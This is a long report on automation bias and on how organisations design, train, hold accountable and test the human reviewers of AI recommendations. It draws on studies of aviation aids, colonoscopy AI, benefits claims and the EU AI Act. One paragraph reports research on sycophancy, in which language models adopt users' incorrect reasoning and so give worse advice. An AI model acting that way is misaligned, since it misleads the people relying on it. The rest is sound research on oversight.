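The order in which people see an AI's advice and the evidence behind it also affects how much the advice sways them. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four Amazon products, each with an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews. The summary swayed opinions more when people saw it before the reviews than after, while the reviews had a similar influence either way. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, and often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them. The results suggest that someone checking an AI's account of a case file will depend less on it if they read the file first. The experiment cannot show that reading the reviews first led to better choices, because the opinions had no right answer.

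A stricter method is *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they can accept the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which people had to give their own answer first, wait for the advice, or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone, but participants rated the most effective designs worst. An employer who adopts one can expect complaints, and some staff may type any answer to get past the screen.

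Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. The methods helped least with people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the most help. *Who Does What?* (2026), on the roles people give language models in decisions, notes that forcing has worsened automation bias in some settings.

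*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested forcing questions on office writing. The 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five projects, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no questions.

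The researchers recommend the question about assumptions because the group that saw it missed the fewest errors. But that group did significantly better only than the group that saw the "what if" question, and neither differed significantly from the group with no questions. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group was less likely than the group without questions to judge the work correctly. The experiment is therefore poor evidence for either question. Separate interviews with 12 people suggest a more modest benefit, because the questions often prompted them to return to source material they had barely looked at.

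Answering first may also make people cling to their answers, as clinicians seem to have done in four of the medical studies described earlier. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped very little afterwards. Answering first suits cases where the person is good at the task and the AI's errors have serious consequences, but it may do more harm than good where the AI's judgement is much better than the person's.

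Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's advice also takes time. If an unaided decision takes six minutes, making one for each of 60 cases takes six hours, and the AI saves the reviewer almost no time. An organisation can reduce the time needed by asking for a first answer only on high-risk cases, or by asking a narrower question, such as what one document says.

### One benefits claim on two screens

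Suppose a hotel worker claims a benefit for people who earn less than £1,500 a month on average. The worker sends in three monthly payslips, for £1,310, £1,290 and £2,380. The last includes £1,080 of back pay, which the rules exclude. The AI counts the back pay by mistake, calculates an average of £1,660 and concludes that the worker earns too much. The correct average is £1,300, so the worker qualifies.

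On the first screen, the benefits officer sees "Refuse" in large type with a confidence score of 94%. Below it, a well-written paragraph gives average earnings over three months as £1,660, which is above the £1,500 limit. The payslips are in an attached file. The officer can check that the average is over the limit, and even recalculate it from the payslip totals, without finding anything wrong. To catch the mistake, the officer has to open the file, read the third payslip line by line and remember the rule about back pay.

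The second screen first shows the three monthly totals, each next to an image of the payslip, and the rule that one-off payments do not count. The officer must then answer whether any of the payslips includes such a payment. A total of £2,380 is hard to miss beside two of about £1,300, and the words "back pay" are on the image. After the officer answers, the screen shows the AI's calculation with the payments it included, and then its recommendation.

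The AI makes the same mistake in both designs. In the second, checking takes less effort and is more likely to reveal the mistake, because the officer compares the advice with a payslip instead of with the AI's own summary. The officer also commits only to one fact, not to a decision on the whole claim, which should leave them freer to accept good advice.

If the second screen adds a minute to each claim, 300 claims will take five more hours of staff time. The office could use the screen only for proposed refusals and for claims where one month's pay differs sharply from the others. Using it for refusals alone would not be enough, because the AI might also approve people who do not qualify.

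The second screen works here because its designer knew that one-off payments cause trouble. It would not help if the AI had not used a letter saying the worker's hours were about to be cut, since the officer would still see only payslips. A list of every document in the file, marking those the AI did not use, would at least show the officer that the letter existed.

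## Training reviewers and keeping their skill

Even with a well-designed screen, a reviewer has to know what to look for and be able to judge what they find. Most organisations prepare reviewers by telling them that the system makes mistakes, but in experiments this has helped less than letting people see the system fail. Reviewers also have to keep their skill, which is difficult if they rarely do the work without the system.

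### Practice, reminders and partners

Practice at the task itself does little to prevent lapses in monitoring. In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey describe experiments by Singh and colleagues in which up to 60 minutes of manual practice on the flight-simulator tasks did not make people better at detecting the automation's failures. A possible explanation is that people miss the failures because of how they divide their attention, and practice may teach them to read a gauge quickly without making them look at it more often.

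Skitka's comparison of single students with two-person crews also tested three sets of instructions. Some participants learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and others that they must. A third group had to check and also received a briefing on omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. In addition, half of all participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. The aid gave six wrong instructions, and participants followed this many on average:

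| Training | Wrong instructions followed |
|---|---|
| Could check | 3.84 |
| Had to check | 3.31 |
| Had to check, with briefing | 2.59 |

Only the briefing made a statistically significant difference. It cut commission errors by about a third compared with the first group. Briefed participants still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, even though they knew the gauges and map were always accurate. The briefing did not reduce omission errors, and Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's journal article on the experiment makes the same distinction. The briefing may have helped only with commission errors because a wrong instruction reminds people of it, while an event that the aid misses does not. The experiment counted only errors, so it can't show whether briefed participants also rejected more of the correct instructions.

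Neither the word "Verify" nor a second crew member affected either kind of error. Participants missed about 31% of the events that the aid failed to announce. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. But the co-pilots had arithmetic to do, and people often make less effort when they share a task. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. A related study also found automation bias in two-person pilot crews, but it did not test pilots working alone.

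An organisation that pays for a second reviewer should therefore not assume it is getting a second independent check. Having the two people judge the case separately before they confer would probably work better, though Skitka did not test this.

### Seeing the system fail in training

To test a different approach, the Berlin group that ran the space-capsule experiments had 24 people supervise the capsule's life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, summarised by Manzey and colleagues). During training, everyone learned that the aid might fail, and one group also experienced a few wrong diagnoses.

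To measure checking, the researchers worked out which readings a person needed to verify each diagnosis, then calculated the share of those readings that the person opened before ordering a repair. Someone who opened three of the four necessary readings would score 0.75. This measure answers Moray and Inagaki's objection to earlier studies of complacency.

People who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly. Of all 24 participants, five (21%) followed a wrong diagnosis during the test. With so few errors, the experiment is much better evidence that the training improved checking than that it prevented mistakes. The group's later experiment with 88 students is stronger evidence that such training prevents mistakes, because students who had already encountered a wrong diagnosis were far less likely to follow one.

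In another experiment, mentioned earlier, Bahner and colleagues used missed alarms in training instead of wrong diagnoses. For half the students, the aid failed to announce two of ten faults, and these students received feedback on which faults they had detected. The others trained with an aid that made no errors. Both groups were told that the aid could fail. In the 100-minute test, the aid missed two faults and later misdiagnosed another.

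When the aid missed its first fault, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning failed to respond in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. At the second missed fault, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group seems to have learned about as much from one miss during the test as the second group had learned from the training. The main benefit of such training may therefore be to prevent harm from the first failure on the job, which could be the most important one on a ship or in a hospital. But the training increased the work of monitoring. Students who had experienced misses opened about a third more readings per minute while the aid reported no fault.

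The training had no effect on how students handled the aid's diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings they needed to verify the diagnoses, and 74% of all students followed the wrong diagnosis. Those who caught it had opened 89% of the necessary readings on earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who did not. About a fifth of the students who followed it had opened every reading they needed, so some may have looked at the readings without noticing the error. The earlier experiment also suggested that experience with one kind of failure does not carry over to the other, since experiencing wrong diagnoses did not make people monitor more closely when the aid reported nothing.

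Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of each function the system performs. The insurance handler in the earlier example might practise on cases where the AI misread a date, applied a rule wrongly, ignored a document, or failed to pass on a doubtful claim.

These experiments tested people soon after training, so they do not show whether the benefit lasts for months. In the task they used, a full check settles whether the diagnosis is right, so extra suspicion does little harm beyond taking more time. When reviewers must rely on uncertain judgement, as in reading mammograms, the same training might make them reject more good advice. An employer should therefore measure the keep rate as well as the catch rate before and after training.

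### Training for users of language models

Recent training for users of language models has affected people's attitudes more clearly than their ability to catch errors. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants played the part of a language model being trained. The 141 people who did this rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 for 133 people in a control group. But trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, perhaps because both sessions discussed AI's limitations. People who feel better informed about AI may still be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong.

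Warnings have also worked poorly. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which warnings that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not work. It also cites an experiment that tried to protect people from AI-generated misinformation by discrediting AI as a source beforehand. This lowered their general trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of the specific false information on their reasoning. This resembles the finding that people who dislike AI still follow its advice.

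Training can also improve the advice that people receive. A language model often goes along with what a user has said, a tendency called *sycophancy*. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, found that people who started with worse answers received worse advice, because the model tended to adopt their reasoning instead of correcting it. Teaching people about AI and how to write prompts made the model less likely to copy their incorrect rankings, though errors still spread through the conversation. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that reviewers who want a second opinion should write down their own answer without showing it to the model, because its agreement means less once it has seen what they think.

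The physicians in Pakistan who followed planted errors from ChatGPT had all taken a course on using such models critically. Sánchez counts that trial among the signs of possible harm. The course did not fully protect them from wrong advice, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because there was no untrained group.

The coding study described earlier comes closest to the Berlin experiments, because participants caught many more silent defects after they saw which of their solutions had been wrong. Some of this gain may have come from practice, but feedback on real mistakes still looks more promising than a general lesson about AI. An employer can give this feedback by using old cases with known answers.

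### What automation leaves for people to do

Training before the job starts may not be enough, because automation also changes what people practise at work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in industrial plants, with examples from aircraft. Designers may automate work because they consider people unreliable, but the operator still has to handle the situations that the designers could not work out how to automate.

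Taking over from automation demands more skill than ordinary work, because something has probably gone wrong and the process may need unusual actions. But an operator who has spent months watching the automation has had little practice at controlling the process. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator brings a plant to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots the target. After a long time without practice, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner, and may be unable to tell whether a fault or their own clumsy control is making the plant respond strangely.

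Knowledge fades too, because people recall more easily what they use often. Bainbridge argues that people learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing the results. Classroom teaching cannot replace this experience. She noted a concern that the first automated plants were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

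An operator who takes over also needs to know what has just been happening. Bainbridge reports that operators who ran plants manually might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to step in without warning doesn't have that time. A reviewer who receives a difficult case halfway through an AI's work may be in a similar position, and would need time to read the file as well as the AI's summary.

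Abstention can create the same problem in an office. In the insurance example, the handler got 15% of the 150 doubtful claims wrong, while the AI would have got a third wrong. If the handler's error rate rose above a third for lack of practice, the insurer would make fewer errors by letting the AI decide those claims too. A new handler who had never worked on ordinary claims might start above that rate.

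Experiments on taking over from automation have had mixed results. When Manzey and colleagues compared their three aids, students had trouble returning to manual control after using the one that carried out the whole repair once they approved it. In an earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, people performed better manually after using the most automated aid, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. However, differences in time pressure and practice make that result hard to interpret. Both experiments were also too short to show what happens to professional skill over years.

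### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence from real work is a Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It covered 19 doctors at four centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the software was on. The study compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months or so before the change and the three months or so after it. It left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived.

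| Examinations | Number | With an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). This is the "6%" in the summary of the *International AI Safety Report* mentioned earlier, but it is about a fifth of the starting rate. At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients instead of 145. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the fall.

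The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI or without it, so something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 of the examinations studied in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the colonoscope, when they do much of their searching.

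The detection rate with AI on is another reason for caution. A randomised trial found that this software raised detection by about 20%, so if nothing else had changed, the rate should have risen from 28.4% to about 34%, but it was 25.3%. Either the doctors had become less effective even with the software's help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The second possibility would also explain some of the fall when the software was off.

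From the same figures, Budzyń and colleagues conclude instead that randomised trials exaggerate AI's benefit if using AI makes doctors worse without it. These trials compare examinations with AI on and AI off, often by doctors who regularly do both. In the Polish centres, AI seemed to add 2.9 points compared with unaided work in the same months, but the rate with AI was still 3.1 points lower than before the centres introduced it. The 3.1-point difference could be due to chance.

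Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost skill in the usual sense. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience. The later period included only about 39 examinations with AI per doctor. They are unlikely to have forgotten so quickly what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without AI after getting used to it. If so, a reminder to search carefully might restore performance, whereas lost skill would require retraining.

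The harm to patients is uncertain. Advanced adenomas carry a higher risk of cancer, and the number doctors found per examination hardly changed. Doctors found six cancers before the software arrived and eight in the later examinations without it. These numbers are too small to rule out an important difference.

### Replies to the colonoscopy study

A commentary quoted by Scimex, a science news service, called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling". In their reply to published letters, Budzyń and two co-authors called for rigorous trials and described the work more cautiously as hypothesis-generating, which fits the evidence better.

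In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some loss of practice may be reasonable when software reliably handles part of a job, because doctors can then give more attention to the rest. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each frame for polyps and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and compare it to the use of calculators and autopilots. They consider it unsafe when hospitals do not preserve the skills people need if the AI is unavailable or wrong.

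This is a good reason not to preserve every old skill, but the Polish study did not measure whether doctors improved at anything else. Another letter, by Levartovsky and Kopylov, cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the bowel wall when AI was on. They worry that doctors wait for the software's marks and so miss growths it does not detect. Budzyń and colleagues agree that the effect could be larger for sessile serrated lesions, which are harder to see and which their detection rate did not include.

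Other evidence suggests that working with AI may not erode doctors' skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on research by Okumura and colleagues, describes the findings as reassuring for colonoscopy with AI. Doctors might learn from software that repeatedly points out growths they would have missed. Whether they learn or lose skill may depend on whether they search for growths themselves before seeing the software's marks.

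### Working without the AI

Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. For hospitals, van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled "AI-off" practice, in routine work or in simulation. Both proposals are sensible, but the research on colonoscopy does not show that they work.

After the software arrived, the doctors in the Polish study still did 47% of the examinations without it. If AI did weaken their unaided performance, regularly working without it was not enough to prevent this. Practice without AI may need to include feedback, which the doctors would not usually have received about adenomas they had missed.

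Turning the AI off for practice also leads doctors to miss more adenomas. Suppose a clinic does 1,000 colonoscopies a year and turns off its AI for 100 of them. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, doctors would miss adenomas in about eight patients whom they would have identified with AI. If the AI were unavailable for another 20 examinations a year, and practice prevented the whole six-point loss seen in Poland, doctors would identify about one more patient in those 20. Even if AI adds only the 2.9 points seen in the Polish centres, they would miss adenomas in about three patients by turning it off for practice. The practice would be worthwhile only if it also helped doctors find enough of the growths that the AI misses.

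Organisations can keep reviewers in practice without losing much of the AI's benefit by having them work on recorded cases with known answers. In work such as reading scans or deciding claims, they can also have reviewers judge some real cases before seeing the AI's answer. The patient or claimant still benefits from the AI, though this takes more of the reviewer's time.

Bainbridge pointed out that simulators can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so operators need general methods for investigating problems as well as rehearsed responses. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to use their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. She also warned against making a computer fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Failures confined to training should damage trust less,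 provided that trainees also learn how rare real failures are.

Practice on known cases also shows whether skill is declining. Sánchez recommends measuring clinicians' performance with and without AI, as do van de Sande and colleagues. An organisation should take its first measurement before introducing the AI, and repeat it with cases of similar difficulty so that a change in difficulty is not mistaken for a change in skill.

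New staff need separate attention because they may never have learned to do the work without AI. Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend regular sessions without AI for trainee endoscopists, and formal assessments of their skill. An insurer could likewise have new handlers decide ordinary claims without AI, with feedback, before giving them the doubtful ones. This would use staff time on claims that the AI could settle at once. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

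## Holding reviewers responsible and testing their work

Even reviewers trained to check an AI's advice need a reason to do it. Many organisations try to give them one by holding them responsible for the decisions they approve. The effect depends on what they are held responsible for, and an organisation will not know whether its reviewers catch errors until it tests them.

### Answering for accuracy or for speed

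Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, had 181 people fly a simulation with an aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. Some participants knew they would have to account for their results, and the researchers varied which results these were. People made fewer omission and commission errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Answering for speed brought no such gain. Nor did answering for how well they tracked a moving target, as Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) recount in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*

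One explanation is that people who expect to justify a decision think about it more self-critically. A simpler explanation is that each group focused on whatever the researchers were going to ask about. People accountable for accuracy had a reason to read the gauges, while people accountable for tracking had a reason to watch the target. Separating these explanations would have required a group that aimed for accuracy but was accountable to nobody. Either way, an employer who wants careful checking should hold reviewers accountable for accuracy. But if the simpler explanation is right, the extra checking may take effort away from other parts of the job.

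Professional pilots responded differently when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some of them accountable for their performance in the experiment with the false engine-fire message. The added accountability had no significant effect, perhaps because pilots answer for their aircraft every day. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes the same pattern in students and commercial pilots. This pattern doesn't show that feeling accountable caused the checking, since a conscientious pilot may do both.

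Accountability may help more when the aid is poor. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students held accountable.

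Outside the laboratory, organisations often judge reviewers by their speed. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without proper review, partly because their performance targets rewarded volume. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors data protection in EU institutions, describes the case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

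### Negligence and deference

How much blame a reviewer deserves for an error depends partly on what they knew. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish *weak automation bias*, in which a person follows the system without consulting accessible evidence against it, from *strong automation bias*, in which the person has attended to that evidence and follows the system anyway. They compare the weak form to negligence and the strong form to deference, in which a person treats the system's judgement as more authoritative than their own.

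On this account, evidence is accessible only if someone with the right expertise could recognise it with reasonable effort. If a heavy workload or a badly designed screen makes checking unreasonably difficult, the reviewer is not negligent for missing the evidence. The benefits officer who had to search an attached file for a line of back pay would have a good defence if the office allowed two minutes for each claim.

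Strong automation bias is harder to judge. A reviewer might admit that the evidence was against the AI but say they followed it because it is usually right. Jovchevski and colleagues consider this explanation inadequate when a decision could seriously harm someone, because the organisation employs a person to judge the particular case. But an AI can still be more likely right than wrong after a warning sign appears, as in the earlier example of the odd laboratory result. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system clearly outperforms people on a task they cannot verify. A fair judgement of the reviewer should therefore consider whether they weighed the warning sign and investigated it where they could, not just the outcome.

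Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts made 560 estimates with AI help. In 67 of them, the experts replaced their own first assessment with the AI's, which made 29 estimates better and 38 worse. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as strong automation bias, but the pathologists could not have known at the time which changes would make their estimates worse. A manager who treated all 67 as over-reliance would be wrong about 29 of them.

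A trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues provides clearer evidence of deference. Participants first judged how likely another player was to cooperate, then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

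Some errors fit neither type. In the Berlin experiments, some students opened every reading but took nothing in, and they did not knowingly defer to the aid. An employer who disciplines reviewers for leaving files unopened would miss reviewers who make this kind of error.

Reviewers may also follow advice to protect themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment tools were reliable, but preferred to use them because doing so reduced their own professional risk. Employers can unintentionally encourage this by requiring a written justification only when reviewers override the AI, which makes agreeing with it easier and safer. An employer could reduce this imbalance by also asking reviewers to justify agreeing with the AI in a random sample of cases.

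### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and policing. Under the current text, published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies that provide these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable reviewers to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias.

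These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products such as machinery, toys and lifts, they will apply from August 2, 2028, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*.

The EU's AI Act includes a duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe it is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that the duty falls on the provider, while the bias arises in the organisation that uses the system and controls the reviewers' working conditions. That organisation has a more general duty to assign oversight to competent people. Enforcement will also be difficult, because proving that reviewers over-relied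 on a system may require knowing the right decision, and many decisions have no agreed right answer.

Awareness is also a weak remedy by itself, since Skitka's briefing on commission errors prevented only some of them.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Separate verification matters because two reviewers do not necessarily check a match independently.

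### Oversight as cover for a bad system

The EDPS lists 12 assumptions about human oversight that it considers false:

| Subject | False assumptions |
|---|---|
| The system | It will operate only in expected conditions. It will hand unusual cases to a person. |
| The system and the person together | Automation does not influence human judgement. A decision is not automated if a person supervises it. Reviewers have the authority to decide. People and machines work better together. Reviewers have suitable means to override the system. Explanations improve oversight. Oversight makes up for a system's defects. |
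| The person | Reviewers know what to do. They are able to do it. Their intentions suit the role. |

Some of these assumptions hold in some workplaces. Explanations, for example, can help when they make an answer easier to check. But it is a mistake to rely on an assumption without checking whether it is true. In Poland, advisers at job centres had formal authority to override a system that sorted unemployed people into categories, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The EDPS also describes a study of 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, who were no more likely to follow fair AI recommendations than unfair ones. They tended to put their company's interests before fairness, so a reviewer who can spot an unfair decision may still not correct it.

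In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies. They rely on people to correct an algorithm's mistakes, but the evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably. Requiring oversight can therefore make a faulty system look safe enough to adopt, and give the agency and the vendor someone else to blame when it causes harm. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both to democratic review. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* similarly argues that the executives and technologists who run the system and design the review should be accountable.

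One reply is that oversight fails because organisations set it up badly. The EDPS adopts four conditions from work by Sterz and colleagues: reviewers need a way to intervene, access to relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and suitable intentions. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. For example, nothing suggests that the radiologists who followed wrong mammogram ratings lacked the freedom to disagree or wanted to harm patients.

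In another reply, Laux accepts that reviewers will sometimes fail and designs institutions with that in mind. Organisations would have to justify using the system, rotate the people who supervise it, involve several people in decisions and allow those affected to go to court. This answers part of Green's criticism because a single reviewer is no longer the only safeguard.

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode wrong scores more often than right ones, so reviewers do not always fail. Green is still right to put the burden of proof on the organisation, because reviewers' success in one workplace is weak evidence that they will succeed in another. An organisation that presents its reviewers as a safeguard should be able to show that they catch errors.

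### Records that reveal little

Organisations often measure how frequently reviewers agree with the AI. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS notes that such a high rate may reflect trust in the tool but also raises questions about whether officers exercise their own judgement.

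The rate at which a reviewer agrees with the system does not, on its own, show how well the reviewer catches its errors. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 950 are right, and two reviewers each override 50 of them, so both agree with the system 95% of the time. The first overrides the 50 wrong recommendations, so every final decision is right. The second overrides 50 of the right ones and approves all the wrong ones, so only 900 final decisions are right.

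Counting approvals is even less informative, because it shows only that cases passed through someone's hands. Many Robodebt notices would have counted as reviewed.

Reviewers' confidence and professed scepticism are not good measures either. The programmers who missed silent defects were confident in their work. The students in Skitka's first experiment underestimated the aid's reliability, yet followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

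General tests of AI knowledge have a similar problem, because someone may know that language models invent facts and still not notice an invented fact in a report. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found 16 scales for measuring AI literacy, only three of which were based on performance.

### Planting errors

A more direct test is to plant errors among a reviewer's ordinary cases. Peh and colleagues use a version of this method in a commercial test they are developing to measure how well people work with AI. Their evidence so far comes from simulated candidates, so it is more useful for designing a test than for predicting how real reviewers will perform.

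The organisation should first collect mistakes its AI has made and choose examples of the most common and the most harmful kinds. For written summaries, Peh and colleagues plant errors that studies have found to be common, such as claims the source does not support and omissions of relevant facts. The test should also include cases the system should have flagged but did not, because reviewers who catch wrong recommendations may still miss these.

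Reviewers must be able to catch each planted error. Before the test, a competent colleague should judge the same case without seeing the AI's answer, using only the information the reviewer will have. If the colleague can't find the right answer, the case tests whether the reviewer has enough information rather than how carefully they check.

The organisation should also find out whether another AI could catch the error. When Peh and colleagues gave a current model a draft containing errors together with its source, it corrected all the errors in all 15 runs. A reviewer who pasted the case into such a model could pass the test without reading anything. Peh and colleagues express the problem as

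P = c + (1 − c)F,

where P is the chance of passing, c is the chance that the AI passes alone, and F is the chance that the person can do their part. The formula assumes that people who can't do it fall back on the AI. If reviewers catch 60% of planted errors and an AI alone catches 50%, F is only 20%. The organisation might then do better to run the second AI automatically on every case and have people look for what it misses.

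A few trial runs are not enough to show that an AI would fail. If it fails five times out of five, its true success rate could still be as high as 45%, at a 95% confidence level. It would have to fail 29 times in a row to show, at the same confidence level, that the rate is below 10%.

The planted cases should arrive at random times, through the usual queue in the usual format. Asking the AI to produce the errors may not work. When Peh and colleagues told a model to state a falsehood about a candidate's materials, it refused all five times and sometimes explained why, which revealed the plan. They now use code to insert the errors after the model replies.

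Reviewers should know that some cases contain planted errors, but not which ones. The organisation must also make sure that these errors cannot affect anyone. The safest approach is to use copies of closed cases and block their results from leaving the office. If someone plants an error in a live case, a colleague outside the review team should keep a record of the correct answer and restore it before the decision takes effect.

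### Counting wrongful overrides

A reviewer who rejected every answer would catch every planted error, so the test also needs correct answers. Peh and colleagues recommend including some statements that are surprising but true, because a reviewer who changes them is reacting to how an answer looks instead of checking it.

Suppose that two reviewers each see 20 planted errors and 40 right answers:

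| Reviewer | Errors caught | Right answers overturned | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 20 (60%) | 2 of 40 (5%) | 1.90 |
| B | 16 of 20 (80%) | 14 of 40 (35%) | 1.23 |

The last column uses a measure from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones from a general tendency to reject answers. It is

d′ = z(H) − z(FA),

where H is the share of errors caught, FA is the share of right answers overturned, and z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a normal distribution. Reviewer B catches more errors but is worse at telling the two kinds of answer apart.

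Even reviewer A's 5% could be far too high. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, then by the break-even formula given earlier, a reviewer who catches 60% of its errors improves accuracy only if they overturn fewer than about 0.6% of its right answers.

Forty right answers are too few to measure such a low rate. A reviewer would have to see nearly 500 right answers and overturn none of them to show with 95% confidence that the true rate was below 0.6%. Ordinary work supplies plenty of right answers. The organisation can have a second person settle every real case that the reviewer overrides, without telling that person which answer came from the AI. The approved cases don't need to be checked for this purpose, because they can't include wrongful overrides.

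### How much 20 planted errors can show

At a 1% error rate, someone who reviews 50 cases a day gets one case with an error every two days on average. Getting 20 would take about 40 working days, and the organisation would have to find out which cases were wrong. If the organisation plants errors, it can test the reviewer on 20 much sooner and already knows which cases are wrong.

A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has an estimated catch rate of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%. Catching 60 of 100 would narrow the interval to about 50% to 69%. The intervals for reviewers A and B overlap, so 20 errors are too few to show that B's true catch rate is higher, let alone to justify a bonus or a dismissal.

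It is fairer to use the results to judge the review step as a whole. Five reviewers with 20 errors each would provide 100 results, although the uncertainty would be somewhat greater than for 100 unrelated results because each reviewer contributes several. The choice of errors also matters because, as Peh and colleagues note, people's performance on one task often predicts their performance on another only weakly. Testing a team on 100 versions of the same misread date, for example, reveals little about whether it would notice a missing document.

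The organisation should also report serious kinds of error separately. If all eight errors a reviewer missed concerned drug allergies, an overall catch rate of 60% would hide the most important result.

### Whether planted errors change vigilance

Airport security staff already work with a similar system, called *threat image projection*. At unpredictable moments during X-ray screening, it shows a realistic but fictional threat, then immediately tells the screener whether they caught it. The EDPS recommends the technique as a way to keep people attentive and explains why it might work, but gives no figures comparing screeners with and without it.

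The claim is plausible, since participants in the coding study caught more silent defects after feedback on their mistakes. But if planted errors make people more vigilant, the test will overestimate how many errors they would catch without the test. Airport screeners search for an object, whereas reviewers often have to resist a recommendation, so evidence from airports may apply better to omission errors than to commission errors.

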